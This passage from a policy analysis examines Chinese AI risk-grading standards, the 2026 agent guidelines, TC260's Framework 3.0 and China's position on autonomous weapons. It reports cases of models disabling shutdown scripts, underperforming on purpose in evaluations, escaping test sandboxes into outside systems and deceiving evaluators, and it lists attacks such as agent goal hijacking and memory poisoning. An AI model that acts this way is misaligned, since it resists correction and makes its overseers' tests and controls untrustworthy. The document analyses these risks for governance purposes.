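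The CAC also presented the scheme modestly, saying in its announcement of Framework 2.0 that the drafters were "exploring risk grading methods" (translation by Geopolitechs). A year later, China National Radio reported that Framework 3.0 put more emphasis on grading and on matching measures to the grade. CAICT's separate scheme for companies ranks risks by priority.

### The draft national standard

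TC260 sought drafters for the standard in September 2025 and published a draft on 15 July 2026 under the name 人工智能应用安全分类分级方法, which Mok (2026) translates as *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Developers and operators of AI applications would use it to do the grading themselves.

China Briefing describes the two-part method. The company first classifies its application by scenario, intelligence and task, which may be content generation, decision support or autonomous control. Scenario and intelligence carry over from the Framework, but task replaces scale of use as the third main attribute. Scale could still affect how severe the harm would be.

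The company then grades the risks by their likelihood and the severity of their effects. An appendix lists derivative risks and risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. The five grades are much the same as in Framework 2.0. The overall grade is the "highest and strictest" one that applies, so a system with several low risks and one major risk is graded major overall.

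This rule is the clearest so far for combining different risks, and it resembles the one in graded network protection. It is a good rule for catastrophic risk because an average would let a company offset a small chance of a disaster with good scores on privacy and fairness. The drawback is that one poorly supported estimate can decide the whole result.

Adding the task is another improvement. A model that advises an engineer and one that operates the machinery may have the same abilities and be used in the same factory, but a person can catch the first model's mistakes before they cause damage.

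Likelihood will be harder to handle, as CAICT acknowledged for AI-assisted weapons. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*. They found existing schemes for grading language-model risks fragmented, and built their own scheme with high, medium and low levels, based on real incidents and a modified version of DREAD. DREAD is a software-security method that scores a threat by its damage, how easily attackers can repeat and exploit it, how many people it affects and how easily someone can discover it.

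Their approach has the advantage of giving assessors something concrete to score, rather than asking them for a bare probability. It fits known attacks best, because incident records contain little about dangers that have not yet occurred and most of DREAD's questions assume a human attacker.

Companies will also have reasons to aim for a low grade. China Briefing advises them to design products and human oversight "around a target tier" to avoid more expensive duties later. Some of these design choices would make systems safer, such as keeping a person in charge of a dangerous machine. But a company could also describe an autonomous system as decision support because an employee clicks "approve" on everything it proposes. Since companies grade themselves, someone else would have to check for this. The draft provides for reassessment when circumstances change.

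The reported deadline for comments on the draft, 13 September 2027, may well have the wrong year. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give that date, and China Briefing calls the 14-month consultation unusually long. But 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, a common consultation period for Chinese standards.

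The standard will probably be voluntary, but state-owned companies may write it into tenders. China Briefing expects that the grades could later support requirements for filing, assessment or licensing. At present, giving its own system the highest grade does not require a company to apply for a permit.

### A worked example: an agent that runs a regional grid

Suppose a regional power company wants an AI agent to dispatch electricity, which means deciding how much each power station should generate so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. If the two drift too far apart, equipment disconnects automatically to prevent damage, which can unbalance the rest of the grid further and cause a large blackout.

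The table applies the attributes in the draft standard, with scale of use added from the Frameworks.

| Factor | The grid agent | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Electricity supply for a region | Very little, since this is plainly critical infrastructure |
| Task | Autonomous control, because the agent sends instructions to power stations | If a dispatcher approves each instruction, it might count as decision support |
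| Intelligence | It forecasts demand, plans ahead and responds to faults | It may be excellent at dispatch and useless at everything else |
| Scale | One control room, serving several million people | Scale could mean the number of users or the number of people affected |

The company then has to look at the individual risks. The grades below are an illustration, not TC260's own.

A bad instruction during a heatwave could black out several cities. Hospitals have backup generators, but some people would probably die, and factories would lose production. A company that has tested the agent for a year, and whose engineers can take over quickly, might consider such a failure unlikely and grade the physical risk as "major". Without the testing, or if engineers had no way to take over, "extremely serious" would be easier to defend.

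An attacker might also hijack the agent. The company might grade this risk as "considerable" because the control system is separate from the public internet. The agent produces nothing for the public to read, so the information risk is low. Under the strictest-grade rule, the overall grade is "major".

The assessors in this example relied mostly on judgement. They had to decide how unlikely a blackout was, and an optimistic and a cautious engineer could easily differ by a whole grade. They also had to decide whether a year of testing was enough evidence when the worst conditions may occur only once in ten years.

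If the company changes the design so that a human dispatcher approves every instruction, a blackout would do the same damage but should be less likely, so the company might lower the physical risk to "considerable". The lower grade is justified if the dispatcher can catch mistakes, for example with ten minutes and an independent forecast to check each instruction. A dispatcher who has to approve one every few seconds will probably accept nearly all of them.

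A sector guide could settle some of these questions, for example by stating how long a dispatcher needs or which tests count. TC260's AI safety working group voted in July 2026 on guides for six sectors, but electricity was not one of them. The guides cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services, and *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that all six were about to go out for public comment.

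The grid's computer systems would already have a level under graded network protection. The company might reuse that level to help assess how severe an attack would be, but it doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes on its own.

### The EU's use tiers and compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act also ranks AI by use. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets legal duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. For some other systems, including chatbots, the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved. Most remaining uses have few or no special duties.

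An agent that dispatches electricity would probably be high-risk in the EU, because the list includes AI used as a safety component in managing the electricity supply. The company could determine this without estimating the probability of a blackout. The Chinese draft can make finer distinctions, such as between a well-tested grid agent and an untested one, but two companies applying it are more likely to reach different answers. The larger difference is that the EU category leads to legal duties, while the Chinese grade so far does not.

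The EU AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Zhang and colleagues explain that this category depends on a model's size and capability, whereas the high-risk category depends on where a system is deployed. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

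Computing power is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, and a small specialised model could be dangerous while staying far below the threshold. But a developer can calculate the figure before anyone knows what the model will be used for or how many people will use it. None of TC260's three factors has that advantage. Intelligence comes closest, but someone first has to decide how to measure it.

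The two systems would therefore complement each other fairly well. China could keep its five grades for applications and add a computing threshold, used only to select models for closer testing. The test results would then matter more than the threshold.

### A model that is dangerous before anyone deploys it

The hardest case for the Chinese scheme is a model that has just finished training. A company's own tests might show that the model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps to make a pathogen, before the company has released it, built a product with it or decided what to do next.

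There is no application scenario or task yet, and use is limited to a few dozen researchers. Only the level of intelligence supports a high grade, and the Framework's principle does not state that one factor is enough. The draft standard may not apply, because it covers applications.

Most unreleased models harm nobody, but some could cause harm before a company grades them for launch. A thief could copy a model's parameters, an employee could misuse it, or it could cause harm during testing. TC260 reports in Framework 3.0 that models trying to improve their test scores have broken out of isolated environments and into real outside systems, which can happen before a model is on sale. If the company releases the model openly, a high grade assigned afterwards comes too late.

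The scholars' drafts could do better here, depending on their definitions. A permit requirement that covered very capable models during development would give the government a chance to intervene before release. The EU's approach also starts earlier. Under its voluntary code for general-purpose models, developers set up a safety framework before they put a model on the market, with risk tiers based on "measurable model capabilities", according to Zhang and colleagues. They also run lighter tests at trigger points, such as when training reaches a given amount of computing. Even so, the Act largely covers models that companies put on the market, so a model kept strictly for research could still fall outside it.

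The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a domestic alternative, their own framework, in July 2025. It grades models by their capabilities, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model close to a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

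Before training, the lab's developers use the known relationship between a model's size and its performance to predict what it will be able to do. They then test the finished model, for example with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. The hypothetical model would probably fail these tests while still in the laboratory, when the result is most useful. The tests only partly measure danger, because answering questions about a pathogen is easier than making one.

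Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such evaluations compulsory for frontier developers, along with the frontier safety policies they propose. They see the numerical thresholds in the national standard on generative AI as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards. This seems too optimistic, because those thresholds mostly concern how often a model gives unacceptable answers or wrongly refuses questions. Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds, but they have yet to set any for dangerous capabilities.

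TC260 could close much of the gap without replacing its scheme. It could extend the standard to cover models as well as applications. It could also apply the strictest-grade rule to the factors as well as to the risks, so that a dangerous test result alone would put a model in the top grade. Developers would then have to grade a model when training ends and again after each major update, even if it had no customers.

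## AI agents and self-improving AI in the texts of 2026

An AI agent is hard to grade by its use, because the same agent may book a flight, delete files and make a payment. On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission published guidelines specifically on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). Later in the year, official texts addressed AI that improves itself and models that had misbehaved in tests.

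### The agent guidelines of May 2026

The guidelines mainly promote agents, listing 19 uses in fields from scientific research to social governance. They also help carry out a State Council plan to raise adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products above 70 percent by 2027. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said agents also need rules because they have a lot of autonomy and extensive permissions, which can lead to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控).

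In one sentence, the text calls for better ways to detect, intervene in, block and recover from "non-compliant" behaviour by agents. The four verbs (发现、干预、阻断、恢复) are in the order they would happen in an incident. For example, if an agent starts deleting the wrong files, a monitoring tool detects it, someone pauses the agent, the system blocks further deletions, and the company restores the files from a backup. Recovery is the least dependable step because some actions can't be undone, such as sending a document to a stranger.

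In the Chinese text of the guidelines, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, the sentence on improving these abilities does not specify who must act and sets no minimum standard or deadline. It appears in a part on technical foundations and calls for developing tools such as detectors of abnormal behaviour. This wording is weaker than the Reuters report in The Straits Times, which said the guidelines "require developers" to improve these abilities.

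The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampered algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Given the other items on the list, the phrase probably means an agent that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions, which is a much smaller problem than AI competing with humans for power. The proposed remedies also come from ordinary computer security. The guidelines call for research on managing permissions, detecting attacks and controlling behaviour, and for exploring a system to evaluate agents' security.

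The passage on decisions is more original. The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into three groups: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user always keeps the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it. The guidelines do not assign specific decisions to these groups, so companies still have to work out whether an agent may pay a bill, delete a file, approve a loan or control a machine.

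Giving the user the final say works well for a hotel booking, which a person can check and cancel, but less well when an agent takes hundreds of steps a minute. It does not help when the user wants the agent to attack someone. For that case, the guidelines rely on people and machines working together to review and block agents' actions.

The guidelines also grade agents by where they are used and how much harm they could do. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and other regulators will decide which uses to permit, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on companies' own assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents. This is sensible for most harms, but an office agent may have access to a company's email, passwords and software, so an escape could begin in an office as easily as in a hospital.

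The guidelines propose platforms where agents would register a digital identity and declare their abilities. Registration would help investigators trace a misbehaving agent to its developer, but an agent that copied itself to other computers would presumably not register the copies.

Geopolitechs observes that the guidelines do not focus on catastrophic risk, and describes an argument common among Chinese experts for treating it as peripheral. These experts say that American scenarios of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", whereas in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can shut it down. This is a good argument about most agents now in use, which have small budgets and narrow permissions. But it depends on the limits holding, and four months later TC260 reported cases in which they had failed.

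### Xi Jinping and Chen Yixin on AI risk

Some people close to government described agents in stronger terms that summer. In Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said that agents had widened the danger from "technical failure" to "loss of control in decisions" (决策失控). He said that an agent may behave unexpectedly after a small error or disturbance, with unpredictable results, and called this risk inherent in the technology. He also asked who would be responsible when an agent signs a contract or carries out a transaction on its own, a question the May guidelines had left open.

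At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said that the authorities should pay close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks, and that AI should always remain under human control, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The point about human control had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023. "Inherent" and "derivative" are technical terms used by CAICT and TC260, so the Party's top leader was now using the experts' way of sorting risks. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the same two terms in September when asked about biological weapons, and may have been repeating Xi.

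In the passages Reuters reported, Xi neither described how people might lose control of AI nor assigned anyone a task. The speech still matters because it gives lower officials a reason to take up the subject and political cover when they do.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote about AI in a government outlet on 13 September. According to The Straits Times, he saw advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a serious threat to China's critical infrastructure and wanted stronger AI security in all areas. This danger comes from who controls the models rather than from a loss of control, since a model that helps a foreign intelligence agency break into a power company is doing what its users want.

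Fear of losing control of AI is a reason to test models thoroughly and perhaps to develop them more slowly, while fear of a rival's models is a reason to catch up. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, argued for catching up in the same Economic Daily article. He said that Mythos had made finding software flaws about a hundred times faster, at less than a thousandth of the cost, and that China must have its own ability to do this. As a security company, 360 stands to gain if the government agrees.

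### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk in Framework 3.0

TC260 released Framework 3.0 the day after Chen's article, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. According to the preface, models had become better over the previous year at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning, and AI was moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar quoted by China Daily, says this is why the new edition pays more attention to agents, whose actions on a computer can have effects in the physical world.

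The preface then discusses recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system helps to design, program or train a better system, which then does the same work faster. TC260 writes that AI has "already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend in which models and algorithms optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

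TC260 presents the self-accelerating trend as already observable but leaves loss of control as an open question. Framework 2.0 had warned of a sudden leap in intelligence without explaining what might cause one. Self-improvement is a plausible cause, so the new warning makes the earlier one more credible.

TC260 was right to mention both speed and direction. Speed makes it harder to follow one of the Framework's own principles, that regulators should "run alongside" the technology (随行伴跑) and keep adjusting their measures. Direction may be the more serious problem, because a model that helps train its successor may pass on faults its developers never noticed, and people may understand each new generation less well than the last.

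The preface proposes no measure against self-improvement, and none of the Framework's entries on inherent risks covers it. One entry instead warns that models trained on badly chosen synthetic data, which is often generated by AI, can drift from reality and become worse. Both dangers are real, because a model can improve from its own output when something outside it checks the results, for example by running the code it has written, and may deteriorate without such a check.

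In the opening paragraph of the first chapter, TC260 calls for active research on "consensus guidelines" (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic risk. The same sentence makes innovation and development in AI the "first priority". The committee does not say who has to agree or what the guidelines should require. Elsewhere in the chapter, it recommends the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work.

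The principle on preventing loss of control is now more specific. TC260 names agents' behaviour as a prominent example and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Xi listed the last three measures at the Politburo study session in April 2025.

### Models that deceive testers and refuse to stop

The strongest passage on control is an entry headed "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 writes that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' orders.

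A box below the entry describes three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to reports from the industry:

- After users told them to shut down, a few models carried on with their tasks by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- A few models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable evaluation.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws or faulty settings to break out of isolation, and intruded into real systems outside.

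A model may do worse on purpose in some tests for dangerous abilities, because a low score can be the favourable result. If it appears too good at hacking, for example, it may face restrictions or retraining.

TC260 names no models or companies, but its first case resembles the tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown. The third resembles the July 2026 escape of an OpenAI agent into Hugging Face's systems. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that this escape started the recent debate on AI safety. Reuters reported that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a testing sandbox of the British AI Security Institute. Thorbecke writes that the model exploited a loophole during cybersecurity testing, and attributes the finding to the US-based organisation Frontier Security.

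According to TC260, such behaviour could make safety constraints fail and allow models to evade human intervention. It calls into question whether people can control or interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid. TC260 thus recognised that a system might keep running after someone tries to halt it, a problem the 2021 Ethical Norms had overlooked.

Models that fail tests on purpose also make the draft grading standard less reliable, because grades depend partly on an application's level of intelligence. Assessors would give such a model too low a grade even if they made no mistakes.

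### From a hypothetical future to reported behaviour

Framework 2.0 described a chain of events in 2025 that TC260 could not rule out. Much of the new material in Framework 3.0 concerns things that models have reportedly done. The table matches the steps of the Framework 2.0 scenario with the closest passages in Framework 3.0's preface, its entry on unexpected behaviour and the box accompanying that entry.

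| Step in the 2025 scenario | Closest passage in 2026 | Evidence TC260 gives in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden leap in intelligence | A self-accelerating trend of self-improvement | States that the trend has already appeared |
| AI acquires outside resources | Models take permissions and resources without authorisation | Reports of models intruding into outside systems |
| AI copies itself | None | None |
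| AI becomes self-aware | None; the model is trying to complete a task | None |
| AI seeks power and competes with humans for control | Models evade human intervention | Reports of models disabling shutdown scripts |
| No step involving deception | Models deceive evaluators and hide their abilities | Reports of models doing worse in tests on purpose |

The biggest improvement in the 2026 entry is that it attributes a model's rule-breaking to the model trying to finish its work, rather than to its having become self-aware. Testers can look for this behaviour. The entry also brings back deception, which TC260 left out of the takeover scenarios of 2024 and 2025.

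The new passages are still well short of evidence for the whole scenario. TC260 writes of "a few models" (个别模型), and the cases in the box come from tests or from models pursuing test scores. Editing a shutdown script to finish a set of problems shows that a model can get around an instruction, but not that it seeks lasting power over anyone or could keep such power if people noticed. TC260 classifies deception and refusal as inherent risks of models, but still treats "escape from human control" as a derivative risk that "may even" arise from AI's wider effects.

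That division partly fixes the classification in Framework 1.0. Developers can now find the warning signs in the part about faults in their own models. But different people may end up responsible for the signs and for the outcome, even though one could lead to the other.

### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

Two of Framework 3.0's entries on AI's effects on cybersecurity fit Chen's warning. According to one, AI makes attacking easier, because someone with little skill can give it orders in ordinary language and may even build weapons that attack on their own. According to the other, defenders fall behind because much of their software looks for known patterns, while AI can keep changing its methods. TC260 adds that AI's uneven development upsets the balance of cyber power, but does not name the countries that are ahead.

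The third entry describes an agent that has a legitimate task but oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack on its own, and carries out the attack. TC260 writes that in a serious case this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without any warning.

The second box explains how an agent could get that far. Models have become much better at reasoning about code and planning many steps ahead, and people give agents access to networks, programs and files. If an agent's behavioural limits, isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate, its faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions. In research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

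This is the most practical description of loss of control in the Chinese frameworks so far. It requires only a capable agent with too much access, not a leap in intelligence or a contest for power. It also makes misuse and loss of control harder to tell apart. Investigators who trace an attack to a company may find that nobody there ordered it, and another government may not believe that finding. The incident channel that China and the United States agreed on later that month could be valuable in such a case.

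The entry implies some remedies by naming the three protections whose weakness creates the danger. Blocking an agent's internet access would prevent it from attacking anyone online, but would also make it much less useful, and the May guidelines call for agents throughout the economy.

### Faults in closed and open models

TC260 criticises the safety mechanisms of both closed and open models. In both cases, it says, developers do not align models thoroughly enough in training, so the models fail to "internalise" (内化) safety rules and depend on protections added around them.

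The drafters object that one company designs these protections by itself in closed models, and that the rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit, and impossible for users to adjust. They object that people may remove the protections from open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy.

The complaint about auditing is strong, because a government that depends on a foreign company's model has to rely on the company's assurances that it is safe. The complaint that users cannot adjust the rules is harder to reconcile with preventing catastrophe, since a user who can loosen a model's safeguards may loosen the wrong ones. TC260 finds this same fault in open models.

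A recent case, however, supports the argument for adjustable models. According to Reuters, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Zhipu, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. A filter that blocks discussion of an attack can hinder the people investigating it. The case is good publicity for Chinese developers, who promote open models partly for defensive work of this kind.

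The document is fairly even-handed about the two kinds of model, but not about countries. It lists export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI and says that "certain countries" (个别国家) maliciously disrupt the supply of chips, software and services. A chip shortage can make a system unreliable, but it is an odd fit for a list that also includes models that deceive their testers.

### What Framework 3.0 adds on agents

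The Framework has its own entries on agents, with four kinds of risk:

- An attacker steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more permissions than it needs.
- The agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from its plan, or has its goal hijacked.
- Attackers tamper with the tools the agent uses, or with the answers those tools return.
- The agent's stored memories become distorted, or someone pollutes or steals them.

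Most of these are ordinary security problems involving an outside attacker or a careless administrator. They are no less important, because a hijacked agent can do as much damage as one that goes wrong by itself.

TC260 also gave agents a separate appendix, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", which is nine pages long in the Chinese text, three times the length of the appendix on grading all AI risks. It followed a 90-page report by the committee on agent safety, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The report identified 11 threats and focused on near-term ones such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But its countermeasures included limits on an agent's autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms", which the newsletter takes as a sign of some concern about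 losing human control.

Thorbecke thinks the Framework was "clearly aimed for Western audiences" because it was also published in English. As with the earlier editions, a translation is weak evidence of the intended audience. The Framework's long discussion of agents fits a domestic purpose at least as well, since it came four months after regulators told much of the Chinese economy to start using them. At the launch, China National Radio reported that companies should build safety into every stage of a product's life, including its withdrawal from service.

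### Debate after the Framework's release

Many Chinese engineers worry more about confused agents than about hostile ones. At the China National Computer Congress in October, Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, said that security specialists never worry about how bad an agent is, because it is clever but naive and very easily misled. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) also reports a case that Wei's description does not quite cover, because nobody is said to have misled the agent. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, said that a student had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, and all the data was lost.

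One speaker at the congress proposed four limits on AI systems. A system would be allowed to plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, use resources but not expand them, use tools but not widen its own permissions, and improve itself but not approve its own evolution.

The last limit addresses a danger that Framework 3.0's preface raises without offering a remedy. If a person had to approve each new generation of a model, the self-improvement loop could not run unattended. But this check would be weak if AI had written most of the new system and most of the tests, because the person approving it might have little to go on besides the AI's own report.

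Chinese companies are openly pursuing self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thorbecke cites the researcher Zilan Qian's argument that China is further along than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for the work.

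People in the industry disagree about how dangerous this is. A paper co-authored by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but waiting for a danger to become noticeable would be a poor plan if the danger is a sudden acceleration in progress.

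On 16 November, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further than Framework 3.0, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Chinese term can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing AI development. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view.

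That restraint is consistent with the rest of the year's texts. CNA (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Their next step was to call for better assessment and filing of agents in a new five-year plan from the Party's central cyberspace commission, as Zhao Jingwu (2026) noted in early December in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*. Zhao stressed that out-of-control agents have an advantage in cyberattacks, since they can search for flaws without tiring while defenders still rely on people. Filing could let regulators ask, before release, how a developer contains its agents. But the plan groups agents with models that run on phones and with humanlike companion services, so the assessments may deal mostly with privacy and emotional dependence.

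## Military AI, autonomous weapons and human control, 2016 to 2026

Several years before TC260 described machines that nobody can stop, Chinese diplomats did so in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person directing each attack. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

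### From a binding protocol to five traits

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not make proportionate decisions, meaning they could not judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians for the military gain. Countries already review new weapons for legality, but the delegation considered these reviews inadequate because they vary from country to country and have no binding force. It also warned that autonomous weapons would lower the cost of war and so make wars more frequent.

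China wanted countries to agree on a definition first. It asked for a strict account of the human role and rejected "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in the talks, as vague. The objection was fair, but China's own later references to "human control" are often no more precise.

By the meeting of April 2018, which 84 countries attended according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), China had a definition of its own. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five traits that China said characterise these weapons:

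- **Lethality:** the weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

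The third and fifth traits are close to what TC260 later called loss of control. However, someone would have to build this weapon without an off switch, whereas the AI in TC260's scenario escapes people who meant to control it.

Kania notes that China left its earlier support for a protocol out of the 2018 paper. But a few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, quotes an account in which China supported a binding instrument throughout. The announcement makes that account more plausible, though the omission gave other governments reason to question China's support.

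The delegation stressed that the ban would cover use only, so countries could still develop, build and store the weapons. This was consistent with China's model, the blinding laser protocol, which does not ban production either. But a ban on use is harder to enforce for autonomous weapons than for blinding lasers. If a drone can fly either by remote control or by itself, the difference may be a software setting, and investigators may be unable to tell from the wreckage which setting the army used.

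### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

In August 2022, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* repeated the five traits, but now used them to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. China proposed that countries prohibit these and regulate the "acceptable" ones. It again suggested the blinding laser protocol as the model for a legal ban.

China said that acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to use them in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend them at any time. The weapons must also comply with the rules of war on distinction, proportionality and precaution. This is a much fuller account of human control than the foreign ministry gave a year later in the Global AI Governance Initiative.

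In 2016 China wrote that autonomous weapons could not make proportionate decisions, but it later said that some could comply with the rule on proportionality. The two statements are compatible if the person in control makes the judgement and the machine carries it out. China did not spell this out, and that division of roles would be hard to reconcile with a weapon that finds and attacks targets in seconds.

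China supports "tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable weapons, which is also how its civilian regulators approach AI. Each country would decide on its own measures. If a government preferred loose rules, the international ban would be the main restraint on its army, so the ban's scope is very important.

### A loitering munition that a human can recall

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an army sends one to look for armoured vehicles. Its software recognises a vehicle and begins the attack without human approval, but an operator watching on video can call it back until the last few seconds.

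| China's trait | Does the munition have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | The warhead can kill a vehicle's crew |
| Autonomy | No | The operator supervises the attack and can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | No | The operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | It attacks only what its software takes for an armoured vehicle |
| Evolution | No | Its software does not change during the flight |

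China proposed a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The munition has only one of them, so it would fall well outside the ban, even though a machine chooses what to attack.

That result is defensible as long as the recall works. But an enemy will often try to jam the radio link, and an army might program the munition to carry on if it loses contact. Nobody could then intervene or stop it, so it would have three of the traits. China's ban would still not apply, because the munition attacks only things that look like armoured vehicles and learns nothing new. If the software mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, no one could prevent the attack.

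This is why critics call the definition too narrow. Kania points out that a weapon would fall outside it if it had even limited human involvement and could tell legitimate targets from others, or if it had a failsafe that shut it down after a malfunction. Kania thinks a ban on weapons with the five traits could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising weapons outside the definition.

The requirement of indiscriminate effect probably narrows the ban most. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would endanger the army that launched it, so few armies would want one, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. Armies want autonomous weapons that can pick out an enemy. The requirement of evolution narrows the ban further, because even a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills everyone in its path would be outside the ban if its software stayed the same.

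China wrote that the traits of unacceptable weapons "include but [are] not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every trait before countries ban it, each added trait narrows the ban, even though such wording normally broadens a definition.

The jammed munition would not fall into China's "acceptable" category either, because that category requires that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and they could not do so here. China's two categories therefore leave a gap for weapons that have some but not all of the dangerous traits, which probably include many of the hard cases. Countries could close the gap by classifying every weapon outside the "acceptable" category as unacceptable. That would make China's proposal fairly strict without requiring any new definitions.

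Other governments' proposals have gaps too. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* compares China's paper with one from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, which also wanted to ban some weapons and regulate the rest. They would outlaw lethal systems that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Their ban is broader than China's because it does not require the weapon to be indiscriminate or able to learn. But a commander ordered the launch of the jammed munition and remains responsible for it, so the European ban might not cover that munition either.

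The Chinese military has defined AI weapons much more broadly than the diplomats defined autonomous ones. Kania quotes a 2011 dictionary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering munition easily fits this definition, whether or not it can be recalled. The diplomats' definition excludes most of what Chinese soldiers would call an AI weapon. This difference does not show that the diplomats were insincere, because the dictionary was seven years old when Kania wrote and defines a technical term, not a category of weapons to ban.

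### China's reasons for a narrow definition

China defended its approach in the 2022 paper by dividing an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and arguing that a machine can handle some of these steps by itself without harming anyone indiscriminately. For example, a reconnaissance drone may fly with a high degree of autonomy but does not kill. This is a good reason to leave reconnaissance drones out of a ban, but it doesn't justify leaving out a munition that performs all four steps.

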